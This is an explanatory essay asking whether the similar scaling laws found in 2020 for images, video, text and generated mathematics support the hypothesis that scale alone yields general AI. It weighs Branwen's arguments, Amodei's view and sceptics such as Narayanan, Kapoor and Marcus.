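# Do similar scaling laws across images, video, text and mathematics support a general scaling hypothesis for AI?

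## What was measured in 2020, and what the scaling hypothesis claims

A neural scaling law is a fitted curve that relates how well a neural network predicts data to its model size (the number of adjustable numbers, or parameters, in the network), the amount of training data, and compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). In October 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that curves of the same mathematical form describe networks for images, video, captioned pictures, and generated mathematics problems. Earlier work had found a very similar curve for text. The scaling hypothesis is the much broader claim that general artificial intelligence comes mostly from making such networks bigger. Some of its supporters took the common curve as evidence for it, but how strongly the curve supports the hypothesis depends on what it measures.

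### Prediction, surprise and the fitted curve

All the networks in question are autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next element of a sequence from the elements before it. In text, the elements, called tokens, are words or pieces of words. To turn an image into a sequence of tokens, a program goes through the pixels row by row and records the red, green and blue values of each as numbers from 0 to 255. Variations of this method work for other kinds of data, which researchers call modalities.

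If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability p, that token's surprisal is log(1/p), which is zero if p is 1. The average surprisal over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A token given a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred has 4.6. A model that had learned nothing about images and gave equal probability to each of the 256 colour values would have a loss of about 5.5 nats per token.

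Even a perfect model cannot avoid some of that surprise. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, a forecaster who knows the exact bias still has an average loss of 0.50 nats per toss, which is the coin's entropy. A forecaster who thinks the coin is fair has an average loss of 0.69 nats. The difference of 0.19 nats is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the forecaster's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match. For any data, expected loss equals entropy plus KL divergence.

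Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, the October study, fitted their measurements with a curve that has two terms as well:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is whichever resource limits training (model size, data or compute), and x₀ is a constant that sets the scale. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large x grows. The other term, the reducible loss, shrinks as a power of x at a rate set by the scaling exponent α. Henighan and colleagues interpret L∞ as the entropy of the data and the reducible loss as the KL divergence between the data and the model. They state that this assumes their kind of network would match the true distribution exactly if given unlimited data, and then unlimited size and compute. If it would not, L∞ also includes the loss from whatever the network can never learn.

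Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu had reported similar curves in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks on increasing amounts of data in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four fields, with exponents from about 0.07 to 0.35. For translation models of a fixed size, a power law plus a constant fitted closely. The networks had very different designs, and within a field a better design lowered the curve without making it steeper. For example, two different architectures for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent, 0.066. Hestness and colleagues concluded that the exponent probably depends on the problem or the data. According to *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), their work did not provide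 a way to predict the performance of a given model.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave such predictions for text. They used a power law with no constant term and found exponents of 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. At an exponent of 0.076, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. The paper's closing discussion left open whether the same relations would hold for images, audio and video, and whether a lower loss improves results on language tasks that people care about. Several of the same researchers took up the first question that autumn.

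### The design of the October study

Henighan and colleagues used a decoder-only Transformer for every modality and changed mainly the data. This type of model predicts each token by weighing the earlier tokens in a fixed window. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of May 2020, is also a decoder-only Transformer.

For images, the researchers took about 100 million photographs from the web and shrank them to 8×8, 16×16 or 32×32 pixels, giving 192, 768 or 3,072 tokens per picture. A separate network also compressed 64×64 versions into 256 or 1,024 codes each. The video data was about 100 hours of web clips, cut into sequences of 16 frames, with each frame compressed to 256 codes. For the image-text pairs, the researchers joined a 32×32 picture to a caption of up to 128 tokens. They trained separate models for text-to-image and image-to-text because models that handled both directions had done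 badly in early trials.

Henighan and colleagues deliberately included mathematics, which differs from the other domains, to probe how general the scaling laws were. A program generated problems in algebra, arithmetic, calculus, probability and other topics. The model read them character by character, and only the characters of the answer counted towards the loss. Each problem has one right answer, unlike a photograph or a sentence, which can continue in many ways. To find that answer, a network has to learn something like an algorithm.

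For text, they used the losses from GPT-3 and the estimate of the best model size from Kaplan and colleagues instead of training new language models. The text curve therefore runs up to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, while the image, video and mathematics models have at most about 3 billion.

The shared architecture varied somewhat between domains. Image and mathematics models did best when deep and narrow, with a width-to-depth ratio of around 5, against about 100 for language, and most of the models for long sequences used only part of the earlier context, to save compute. The smallest models did worse than the trend predicted on video and on the larger images, perhaps because 10,000 parameters are too few to keep track of several thousand tokens. On two generators of probability problems, larger models overfitted and reached a worse loss than some smaller ones, despite higher accuracy,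 and the researchers left both generators out of the main trend. The overall pattern still holds, but the clean lines in the mathematics plots are partly due to this exclusion.

### One form, many rates

To get the compute curves, the researchers took the lowest loss that any of their models reached at each compute budget and fitted the formula to those values. The fitted exponents differ a good deal.

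| Modality | Compute exponent α | Fitted irreducible loss (nats per token) | Compute multiple that halves the power-law term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.048 | none | about 1.9 million |
| Images, 32×32 | 0.10 | 2.21 | about 1,000 |
| Video | 0.14 | 0.95 | about 140 |
| Mathematics | 0.17 | 0.14 | about 60 |
| Images, 8×8 | 0.19 | 3.13 | about 38 |

The last column depends only on the exponent α. Multiplying compute by k halves the term (x₀/x)^α when k^α = 2, so k = 2^(1/α). This gives a k of about 38 for 8×8 images (α = 0.19), about 1,000 for 32×32 images (α = 0.10), and about 1.9 million for language (α = 0.048). Because small differences in α make large differences in k, rounding matters. An exponent listed as 0.10 could be anywhere between 0.095 and 0.105, so k could be anywhere from about 700 to 1,500.

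The scaling laws share the same form, but their exponents differ, even within a modality. For the same photographs, the exponent falls from 0.19 to 0.16 to 0.10 as the resolution rises from 8×8 to 32×32. Each exponent therefore describes a particular dataset tokenized in a particular way, rather than a modality as a whole.

Henighan and colleagues add up the loss over a whole image and estimate how much compute would bring the reducible part down to 1 nat. For 8×8 images the fit gives about 1,900 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), and their models with about a billion parameters came close to 1 nat. For 32×32 images, which are still smaller than most screen icons, it gives 2.7 × 10²⁶ petaflop-days. Both curves are smooth power laws plus a constant, but only the 8×8 curve leads to a nearly perfect model with a feasible amount of compute.

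In text and video, the loss falls along a similar curve as the model gets further into the sequence and has more context, but in images it is highest at the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. The researchers were more surprised that one exponent seemed to carry over. In every modality, the best model size for a given compute budget grew roughly as compute to the power 0.7. However, Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace the high figure for language largely to how parameters were counted and support about 0.5.

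### The missing constant for language

Language looks hopelessly slow in the table. Most of that impression comes from the blank in its third column.

Text certainly has some irreducible loss, since writers have real choices about the next word. But even with the largest GPT-3 models the curve had not bent enough for Henighan and colleagues to estimate it, and they fitted language with no constant at all. Its exponent of 0.048 therefore refers to the whole loss, while every other exponent in the table refers to what is left after subtracting L∞. (The captions in the image-text models behaved the same way, and their fits have no constant either.)

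If the loss is a constant L∞ plus a power law with exponent α, leaving out the constant makes the slope look too shallow. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss is α times the share of the loss that is reducible (the part above L∞). An underlying exponent of 0.178 would therefore look like 0.048 wherever about 27% of the loss was reducible.

Pearce and Song's exponent of 0.178, the rate at which the reducible loss of language falls with compute, comes from a corrected version of a 2022 fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, whose study is usually known as Chinchilla after the model it produced. The original fit gave text a constant of 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce it from the published plots and found that the original optimiser had stopped too early. They also found that the reported confidence intervals were so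 narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, while Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500. The corrected constant is 1.82. Under the corrected fit, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times as much compute. The constants as first published give an exponent of about 0.155, which means halving the loss takes about 90 times as much.

Fifty or ninety is far below 1.9 million, and it puts language in the same range as mathematics and small images. The comparison is rough, because the text, the tokens and the method of counting compute all differ between the studies. Pearce and Song attribute Kaplan and colleagues' shallow slope to the combination of the missing constant, the small models and the exclusion of the parameters that encode the vocabulary. The 2020 exponents for language and vision are different quantities, so comparing them doesn't show that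 language scales far more slowly.

### Is the constant really entropy?

The interpretation of the loss floor as the entropy of the data holds up well for small images. Henighan and colleagues estimated the floor for 8×8 images from the trend with compute and again from the trend with the amount of data, and got 602 and 599 nats per image. The two estimates could have differed much more, since they extrapolate along different axes.

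In mathematics, however, the answer follows from the question, so the entropy of the answers should be zero, as Henighan and colleagues acknowledge. Their fits still give a floor of 0.14 nats per token in the compute trend and 0.28 in the model-size trend. This floor cannot be randomness in the data. Part of it may come from the test problems, which were harder than those in training, and part from a training setting that they suspect distorted the compute trend.

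*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives similar evidence from a related problem. It studies networks that learn to rebuild a language model's internal signals from a small number of active features. A large enough autoencoder can rebuild its input perfectly, so the researchers expected no irreducible loss, but the fit was substantially worse without one. They guess that the signals contain some unstructured noise, which the network learns extremely slowly. They measured an exponent of 0.04 on pure random noise, against about 0.26 on signals from a real model. Over any range that is practical to test, a component that improves that slowly looks much like a constant.

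A further difficulty with ordinary text, as *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out, is that nobody can compute the split between entropy and excess loss from the corpus alone. Each passage shows only the continuation its author wrote, so one would have to ask people how many others were reasonable. Extrapolating the curve avoids this problem, but only if the assumption about a perfect model in the limit is right. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues had more cautiously included mislabelled examples and other causes of imperfect generalisation in the floor, along with true randomness.

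The entropy reading therefore seems to be well supported for tiny images and an interpretation elsewhere. The power law itself also lacks an agreed explanation. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason cross-entropy falls this way as unclear.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The best-known statement of the scaling hypothesis is Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to GPT-3. GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than its predecessor, and its loss stayed close to the curve for smaller models. It could also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to.

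In Branwen's version of the strong scaling hypothesis, once someone has found an architecture that scales and applies fairly uniformly to different problems, it is enough to train larger networks on more varied tasks and data. Then "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally", because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all of it. On this view, a powerful network is a weak network made bigger, much as a human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. Branwen saw OpenAI as a company betting on this hypothesis.

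The weak scaling hypothesis is Branwen's name for the view that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, seemed to hold. On this view, general intelligence requires finding the right algorithms and rebuilding something like a mammalian brain module by module. Each module will be very large and expensive and will improve with scale, but people still have to invent and tune the modules one at a time. Branwen inferred this view from how DeepMind worked, and the laboratory had not adopted the label.

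Both hypotheses say that scale is necessary, so evidence that scale helps does not favor either one. They differ on whether anything important remains to be invented. The strong version also doesn't specify how much scale is enough. Branwen worries in the essay that prediction might lead to intelligence in principle but require more text than exists, or networks many orders of magnitude larger than we can build. The 32×32 images are a small example of how this can happen even when the scaling curve is perfectly regular.

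### Three claims that run together

Much of the confusion about the 2020 result comes from treating three claims as one: that loss falls predictably as scale increases, that skills improve as loss falls, and that scale alone is enough for general capability.

The October study measured loss and found that it falls predictably, along the same form of curve in every modality tested. This finding may be called loss universality. It concerns prediction error on the kind of data the model trained on, or data close to it, and is consistent with the weak hypothesis.

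A skill is the ability to do a kind of task, measured by counting successes. Kaplan and colleagues had listed it as unsettled whether skills improve as loss falls. The loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, most of them easy or dull, so it can hide differences in skill. In Branwen's example, a model that always matches "he" and "she" to the right person beats one that guesses at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. A reader would notice the difference at once, but it would hardly show on a plot of the loss. A large drop in loss might also come from better guesses about details such as the texture of grass, with little gain in skill. The October study also tested image classification and harder mathematics, and on the probability problems larger models had a worse loss but a higher accuracy, which suggests that loss and skill don't always improve together.

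The strong scaling hypothesis claims that scale alone is enough for general intelligence. For this to be true, skills must improve as loss falls, the compute people can actually obtain must lower the loss far enough, and better prediction must reward everything that general intelligence requires. A DeepMind researcher of the kind Branwen describes could accept every number in the table and agree that a better predictor of text is a better writer, but still expect to spend the next decade working out long-term memory and exploration.

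## The case that common scaling laws support the hypothesis

The October study measured prediction error, so anyone who counts it as support for the strong scaling hypothesis needs a way to get from prediction error to general capability. Supporters in 2020 had one. Laid out as premises, it goes like this:

1. One recipe works on unlike data, from photographs to algebra.
2. So GPT-3's success was neither a fluke nor peculiar to language.
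3. Prediction error can keep falling only if the model learns the structure behind the data, such as grammar, facts, arithmetic and people's motives.
4. So larger models, trained on more varied data, will become more generally capable.

The scaling curves are mostly evidence about whether the recipe carries over from text to other data. The argument depends mostly on the claim about structure, which needs separate evidence.

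### One recipe, many kinds of data

Early in 2020, Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that their scaling curves for text would extend to other generative models, and the results of Henighan and colleagues bore this out. The conjecture could have failed, because even after GPT-3, networks might have done well on text only because people write to be understood and put facts and reasoning on the page. The result for mathematics is the most striking, since working out a derivative has very little in common with guessing the colour of the next pixel.

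The regularity also holds for individual pictures. A smooth average can hide irregular individual trends, so the researchers picked a thousand test pictures at random and measured the loss of every 32×32 model on each one. For nearly every picture, the loss also followed a power law plus a constant. Between a model with 100,000 parameters and one with 400 million, the loss typically improved most on colourful, complicated scenes with people or crowds, and least on black-and-white pictures and plain backgrounds. This is what one would expect if larger models pick up more of what is in a scene, although a crowded scene also contains more to predict.

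In their discussion, Henighan and colleagues came close to stating the scaling hypothesis. They observed that machine learning researchers often find something a system can't do and change the algorithm to fix it. They suggested that "perhaps" many capabilities instead lie on a spectrum that increasing scale unlocks continuously, and gave GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt as a hint of this. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records a less cautious remark from a participant, that the growth of capabilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". The loss did behave rather like that, but the question is whether capabilities did too.

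The researchers trained a separate network for each kind of data. The same method worked each time, but nothing the video model learned improved the mathematics model. Their result therefore shows that the method is general, which is weaker than showing that a system built with it is general. To conclude that such a system would be general, supporters also need an argument about what a network must learn in order to predict well.

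### Why prediction might require understanding

Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had made a version of that argument a year earlier in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. They collected web passages in which somebody quotes a French sentence and then gives the English. To predict the English words well, a model has to translate the French. Translation is therefore text prediction scored on certain stretches of text, and the same is true of answering questions or summarising an article. So a model with the lowest possible loss on all the text would also have the lowest possible loss on each of the tasks in it.

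That argument is sound, but it applies to a perfect predictor. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that the problem is then whether anyone can train a model that far. In their preliminary experiments, large models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

Branwen's argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* concerns what happens as a text model's loss, measured in bits per character, falls during training. His figures are illustrative and come from his experience of watching small networks train.

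| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has picked up |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every character is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3–4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| About 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to start making sense |
| 1–2 | A few sentences at a time that sound human |
| About 0.7 | Human performance |

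The early gains are large and easy to achieve. Learning that "e" is common and "z" is rare removes about three bits per character, though the output is still gibberish. Later gains are tiny because the remaining mistakes are rare. Branwen estimates that keeping track over ten sentences of whether someone in a story is alive or dead saves under a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, even less than getting the pronouns right.

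Branwen argues that the last 0.4 bits or so between a good model and a person consist of everything the model still gets wrong, such as predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer, or losing track of who is plotting against whom at a dinner party. By that stage the model has learned the easy statistical patterns, so it can lower the loss further only by getting such things right. He sums this up as "The last bits are deepest." He compares this to the differences between people. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug of tea without dropping it, and the differences show up in rare and unfamiliar decisions, a few of which can ruin a life. A small improvement in average decision quality can therefore matter a great deal if it falls on those decisions.

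Branwen accepts that a network will at first lower its loss by memorising. A table of a few thousand sums takes up less room in a network than a general procedure for addition, so the network learns the table. With enough varied data, the table would take up more room than the procedure and still miss cases, so the network learns the procedure instead. This is why he thinks scale changes what a model learns, as well as how much.

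In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, Branwen describes the drawback, which is that a model will memorise a huge number of facts before it learns to reason. Memorising facts reduces the loss a lot, while reasoning only rarely helps predict the next token. This would explain why small models reason badly. It also makes the argument hard to refute, because a supporter can always say that a model that fails to reason is still too small.

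Branwen calls the argument logically impeccable but admits that it had never convinced him. He worried that it might take too much text or too large a network, and that a real network might use all its capacity to absorb more facts and never get any further. GPT-3 changed his mind because it gained new abilities at an affordable scale. So even the argument's best-known advocate accepted that prediction leads to understanding in practice only after seeing what trained models could do.

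### Picture models after the curve flattens

If the last small reductions in a model's loss reflect the deepest learning, the model should keep gaining skill after its loss has almost stopped falling. Henighan and colleagues tested something close to this prediction with images.

They took the models they had trained to predict 32×32 photographs and turned them into classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, shrunk to the same size. They replaced the part of each network that predicts pixels with a new single-layer classifier, whose input was the average of the last layer's signals over all the pixels. Then they fine-tuned the whole network, which means they trained it further, this time on the labels. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on the labels alone, from random starting values.

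The earlier training on pixels made almost no difference to small networks but a big difference to large ones, which overfitted without it. Among the pretrained networks, both the classification loss and the error rate fell as a pure power law in model size. This trend continued past about 10 million parameters, where the curve for predicting pixels had already begun to level off.

The pixel loss appeared to flatten because its fitted curve includes a large constant, 2.20 nats per token, that larger models can't reduce. Going from 10 million to 400 million parameters lowers the fitted loss by only 3%, from about 2.41 to 2.33 nats per token, but it lowers the reducible part by nearly 40%, from about 0.21 to 0.13. The models were still getting steadily closer to the true distribution of images.

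Henighan and colleagues concluded that a lot of important information about what pictures mean lies in the last few bits. Branwen makes the same claim about another modality, and had noticed something similar in work on large image classifiers, which kept improving at other tasks after their score on the original task had nearly levelled off.

However, the researchers offered a second explanation. Training on pixels may act as a regulariser, keeping a large network from overfitting to the labelled photographs. Bigger networks could then do better because they can use their extra size without overfitting, even if the last bits contain nothing special. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because size and pixel loss changed together. Comparing networks of the same size at different pixel losses would help. In either case, the networks needed labels to become classifiers, so this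 is evidence that better prediction makes a skill easier to teach, and much weaker evidence that the skill appears without teaching.

Supporters could point to GPT-3 as evidence that larger models gain skills nobody taught them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) considered the possibility that GPT-3's lower loss came only from modelling spurious details of the training text. To check, it tested models of eight sizes on a wide range of tasks, and it reported consistent gains. One of the tests was LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage and is built so that the final sentence isn't enough to guess it. When the prompt included a few solved examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, accuracy fell by almost 20% for the smallest model and rose by 10% for the largest. However, GPT-3 scored 79.3% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to stories and instructions, compared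 with 85.6% for a smaller system with special training and 95.6% for people.

To see how such a skill develops, Henighan and colleagues asked GPT-3 and smaller versions of it "What is 6 times 4?" and measured the probability each gave to different numbers. The smallest models put more probability on small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger ones shifted towards multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest confidently chose 24. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as the models grew, although a person reading only their answers would have seen distinct stages. This is just one multiplication problem, but it shows that a smooth curve and an apparent jump in ability can both accurately describe the same models.

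### Harder mathematics

The mathematics experiments tested whether models could solve problems harder than any they had trained on. Henighan and colleagues reported that larger models do better on these problems but also, in apparent contradiction, that model size gives no benefit to what they call "strong generalization".

The program that generated the problems has a difficulty setting. The researchers trained networks on levels 3 to 10 and tested them on levels 1 to 19, so the test included problems harder than any in training. Level s has roughly 10^s different problems, so a network would see the thousand or so problems at level 3 repeatedly during training but might never see some of those at level 9 or 10.

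At every level, including those above 10, the loss fell with model size along a fairly smooth power law plus a constant, so in this sense extrapolation improves with size. But when the researchers compared models of different sizes at the same training loss, the differences between them nearly vanished.

If a small network trained for a long time and a large network trained briefly reach the same training loss, they will do about equally well on level 15 problems. If both keep training, the large network will reach a lower training loss than the small one can, and it will then do better at level 15 as well. As far as these experiments could tell, the extra size helps only by lowering the training loss.

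Images gave the same result. When the researchers tested models trained on web photographs on ImageNet, a model's loss depended on how well it predicted the web photographs, and its size made no further difference. Kaplan and colleagues had found much the same when they trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another.

Two models that reach the same loss in different ways also have about the same skill on new problems. This partly supports the scaling hypothesis, because it suggests that the loss is a meaningful summary of what a model has learned and that lowering it, by whatever means, should also improve that skill.

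However, Henighan and colleagues expected that some loss would remain above level 10 even if the training loss went to zero. A child who has properly learned long multiplication can apply it to longer numbers, with more effort and some slips. A network that is perfect up to level 10 but unreliable at level 12 hasn't fully learned the general procedure. If their expectation is right, a network can predict its training data perfectly without learning all of the structure behind it, because it only has to learn enough to cover the range of that data. The obvious remedy is to widen that range until it includes nearly everything important, so the variety of the data matters as much to the argument as the size of the network.

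### What a picture is worth

The captioned pictures provide the weakest of the study's links between loss and understanding. Henighan and colleagues measured the model's loss on captions with the right picture and again with a blank one. The difference estimates the mutual information between picture and caption, which is how much knowing one helps to predict the other.

A model that has never seen a blank picture does unusually badly with one, which inflates the difference. To correct for this, the researchers trained the models for another 10,000 steps on captions, half with pictures and half without. Without this extra training, the estimates were about twice as large.

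The paper estimates that a 32×32 picture provides about 8 nats of information about its caption. Its best captioning models had a loss of about 3.4 nats per word, so the picture was worth between two and three words. Even that may be too high, because the paper gives the same 8 nats for models that generate pictures from captions, but reports that those models extract much more information than the captioning models do.

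The largest text-to-image models used about 10% of the information in a caption when generating a picture. Each doubling of model size raised this share by about the same small amount. Henighan and colleagues estimated that reaching 20% would take about 3 trillion parameters. Their largest text-to-image model had under 700 million, and their largest captioning model had about 157 million.

These numbers are only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the pictures were tiny, the models were small, and many of the captions had little to do with their pictures. But the loss on these captioned pictures also improved smoothly with model size, and a reader who saw only those curves could not have told how little the models connected the words to the image.

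### Did GPT-3 halve GPT-2's loss?

Branwen used the drop in loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to illustrate how much a further drop might bring. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, GPT-2 had a loss of about 3.3 and GPT-3 "halved that loss" to about 1.73. This comparison is mistaken because it mixes units.

The GPT-2 figure starts from a perplexity of about 10, which means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Branwen converted this to a loss of 3.32 bits by taking the logarithm to base 2. The GPT-3 figure comes from a fitted formula for loss against compute, 2.57 × C^(−0.048), with C at 3,640 petaflop-days. The formula gives 1.73 nats. Henighan and colleagues list the same law in nats per token.

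In nats, GPT-2's loss is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.30. The fall from 2.30 to 1.73 is about 25%.

Even the 25% figure compares results on two different tests. Radford and colleagues measured GPT-2 on a held-out sample of WebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For GPT-3, 60% of the data came from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from books, Wikipedia and an enlarged WebText. However, both models were evaluated on two of the same tests, and converting their perplexities on those tests to nats gives a fairer comparison.

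| Test | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-3 perplexity | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own kind of text | about 10 | about 5.7 | about 25% |
| Penn Tree Bank (older, general text) | 35.8 | 20.5 | about 16% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 3.00 | about 49% |

The loss halved on LAMBADA, the test that depends most on following a whole passage, and fell by much less on ordinary text. That fits rather well with Branwen's idea that the later gains come from the harder parts of language. But these are only two tests, and a significant minority of LAMBADA seems to have been in GPT-3's training data, though the researchers thought this had a negligible effect on the score.

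The correction does little to weaken his broader argument and may even strengthen it. If GPT-3's new abilities came with a drop in loss of a quarter rather than a half, each reduction in loss brought more ability than he thought. He also imagined a successor trained with a thousand times as much compute, whose loss would drop by roughly another 30%, to 1.24. He presented this as a smaller step than the last one, but in consistent units it would be slightly larger.

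Branwen asked in the essay what a model would gain from that and answered, "I don't know." He said he knew of nobody who did, and of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did. In a note from December 2020, he added that almost no researcher had been willing to go on record about which abilities models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would have.

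This leaves a large gap between loss and general capability. Someone could predict the next model's loss to two decimal places without knowing whether it could plan a week's work. Supporters were betting that valuable new abilities would appear, as they had before, but could not say which ones or when. Later researchers tested the link between loss and particular skills more directly.

### Amodei's list

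Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was at OpenAI in 2020, and the October paper credits him with advocating a broad study of scaling laws. He still holds a version of the scaling hypothesis. In early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what the hypothesis is now that companies do much more than train models to predict text. Amodei replied that he has held the same view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued there that clever new methods matter very little and that only a few things matter much, of which he recalled listing seven.

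Three of the seven are amounts: raw compute, the quantity of data, and how long the model trains. Of the other four, one is the quality and breadth of the data, and another is an objective function (the score that training tries to improve) that "can scale to the moon", meaning that it stays useful however large the model gets. The last two concern normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable so that training doesn't break down.

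Amodei treats the scaling laws for text prediction as one example of this hypothesis, and he puts a lot of weight on the breadth of the data. He recalled that GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction, and that getting better at predicting that fiction didn't help much with other tasks. In his account, generalisation began with GPT-2, which trained on text from across the web. If he is right, a falling loss isn't enough for generalisation, because GPT-1's loss on fiction fell too. The mathematics models' results at level 11 and above agree with this. Branwen's strong hypothesis also requires varied data, but people tend to omit that when they shorten it to "scale is all you need".

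The item about objectives broadens the hypothesis. Predicting the next token is one objective that scales, and Amodei counts reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal, as another. He says Anthropic sees the same scaling there, though Patel pointed out that no scaling law for it is publicly known. The October study didn't test reinforcement learning. A believer in the weak hypothesis might also count a new objective as one of the inventions they think are necessary. The disagreement is then about whether the list of necessary inventions is short and already complete, as Amodei thinks, or will keep growing.

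Patel objected that a system with the real core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. He attributed the objection loosely to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Amodei agreed that there is a puzzle, since models train on trillions of words, more than any person ever sees. He suggested that training a model is something between human learning and human evolution, but said he didn't know the full answer and guessed that it probably doesn't matter.

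## The sceptical view and the conditional view

Amodei guessed that it probably doesn't matter why models need so much more data than people do. Many sceptics think it matters a great deal. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the example of learning to drive. Florida requires 50 hours of supervised practice, which was enough for the article's writer to pass the test and drive for 14 years without an accident. The article describes researchers who have left leading AI companies because they believe evolution gave the human mind some basic ingredient of intelligence that a Transformer can't learn from text. Some blame the network's structure, and others blame how companies train it.

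Other sceptics object only to the inference from a scaling curve to general capability, not to the network or the training. The distinction matters because a language model that could plan a week's work would count against the criticism of the network, but critics of the inference could still say that no scaling curve had predicted it.

### What the curve leaves out

In *AI scaling myths* (2024), an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that scaling laws give no assurance that larger models will keep gaining new abilities. They accept that models improve with striking regularity over many orders of magnitude, but this improvement is in perplexity, which is another form of the loss. Users care about new abilities and very little about perplexity. Larger models have brought new abilities so far, but nobody has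 found a comparable law for them.

They add in a footnote that an ability would become predictable if someone found a measure of it that changed smoothly with scale. One such measure was the probability GPT-3 assigned to 24 as the answer to 6 times 4, which rose smoothly with scale. Such measures are hard to find, though, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest why new abilities might stop appearing. If language models can do little beyond the tasks in their training data, more data will stop helping once it no longer adds new tasks. They called the evidence for this view incomplete but leaned towards it, partly because the models of 2024 did badly on tests of how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar problems. That support has weakened, because later models do far better on ARC-AGI, a set of such problems devised by François Chollet,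 whom Narayanan and Kapoor list as a fellow sceptic.

A trend line also doesn't show when the trend will end. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s and airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s, both largely because more speed was no longer worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none. Yet they also saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their argument doesn't support that much confidence, because if nobody can predict which abilities the next increase in scale will bring, nobody can rule any out with near certainty.

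Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that measurements could refute the claim that error falls as a power law of compute, but not the claim that new cognitive abilities will emerge as error falls, because the second claim doesn't specify which abilities or when. They call these claims the weak and strong versions of the hypothesis, though Branwen uses those words differently. They attribute the difficulty to a lack of good tests for cognitive abilities in algorithms. Branwen concedes much of this by saying "I don't know".

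In 2024 Narayanan described a limit on what models could learn, but the limit he now describes is mostly on what people will delegate. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he says that he and Kapoor are "not AI skeptics" and that AI may transform work as much as electricity did. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him from the interview as expecting AI to do any task in the economy that people can specify precisely enough. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify, such as deciding what to do next, because so many unforeseeable things could go wrong that they will be reluctant to hand it over.

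Narayanan and Kapoor have also co-written a paper that, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan defends their view that AI is a normal technology "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance from AI systems that improve themselves. None of this undermines their point about perplexity, but someone can accept that point and still expect AI to become extremely capable.

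### Approximating a function and learning it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thinks neural networks lack something that more data can't provide. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) defines the scaling hypothesis as the idea that adding data and chips would be enough to reach AGI. He estimates that around half a trillion dollars has been invested in it.

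His technical argument is much older. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he describes a language model as an extremely good approximation of the function that describes how people use language. But he says that approximating a function is not the same as learning it. A polynomial fitted to one stretch of a sine wave can match it there to several decimal places and then diverge rapidly towards infinity just outside that stretch, a mistake that someone who had recognised the sine wave would never make.

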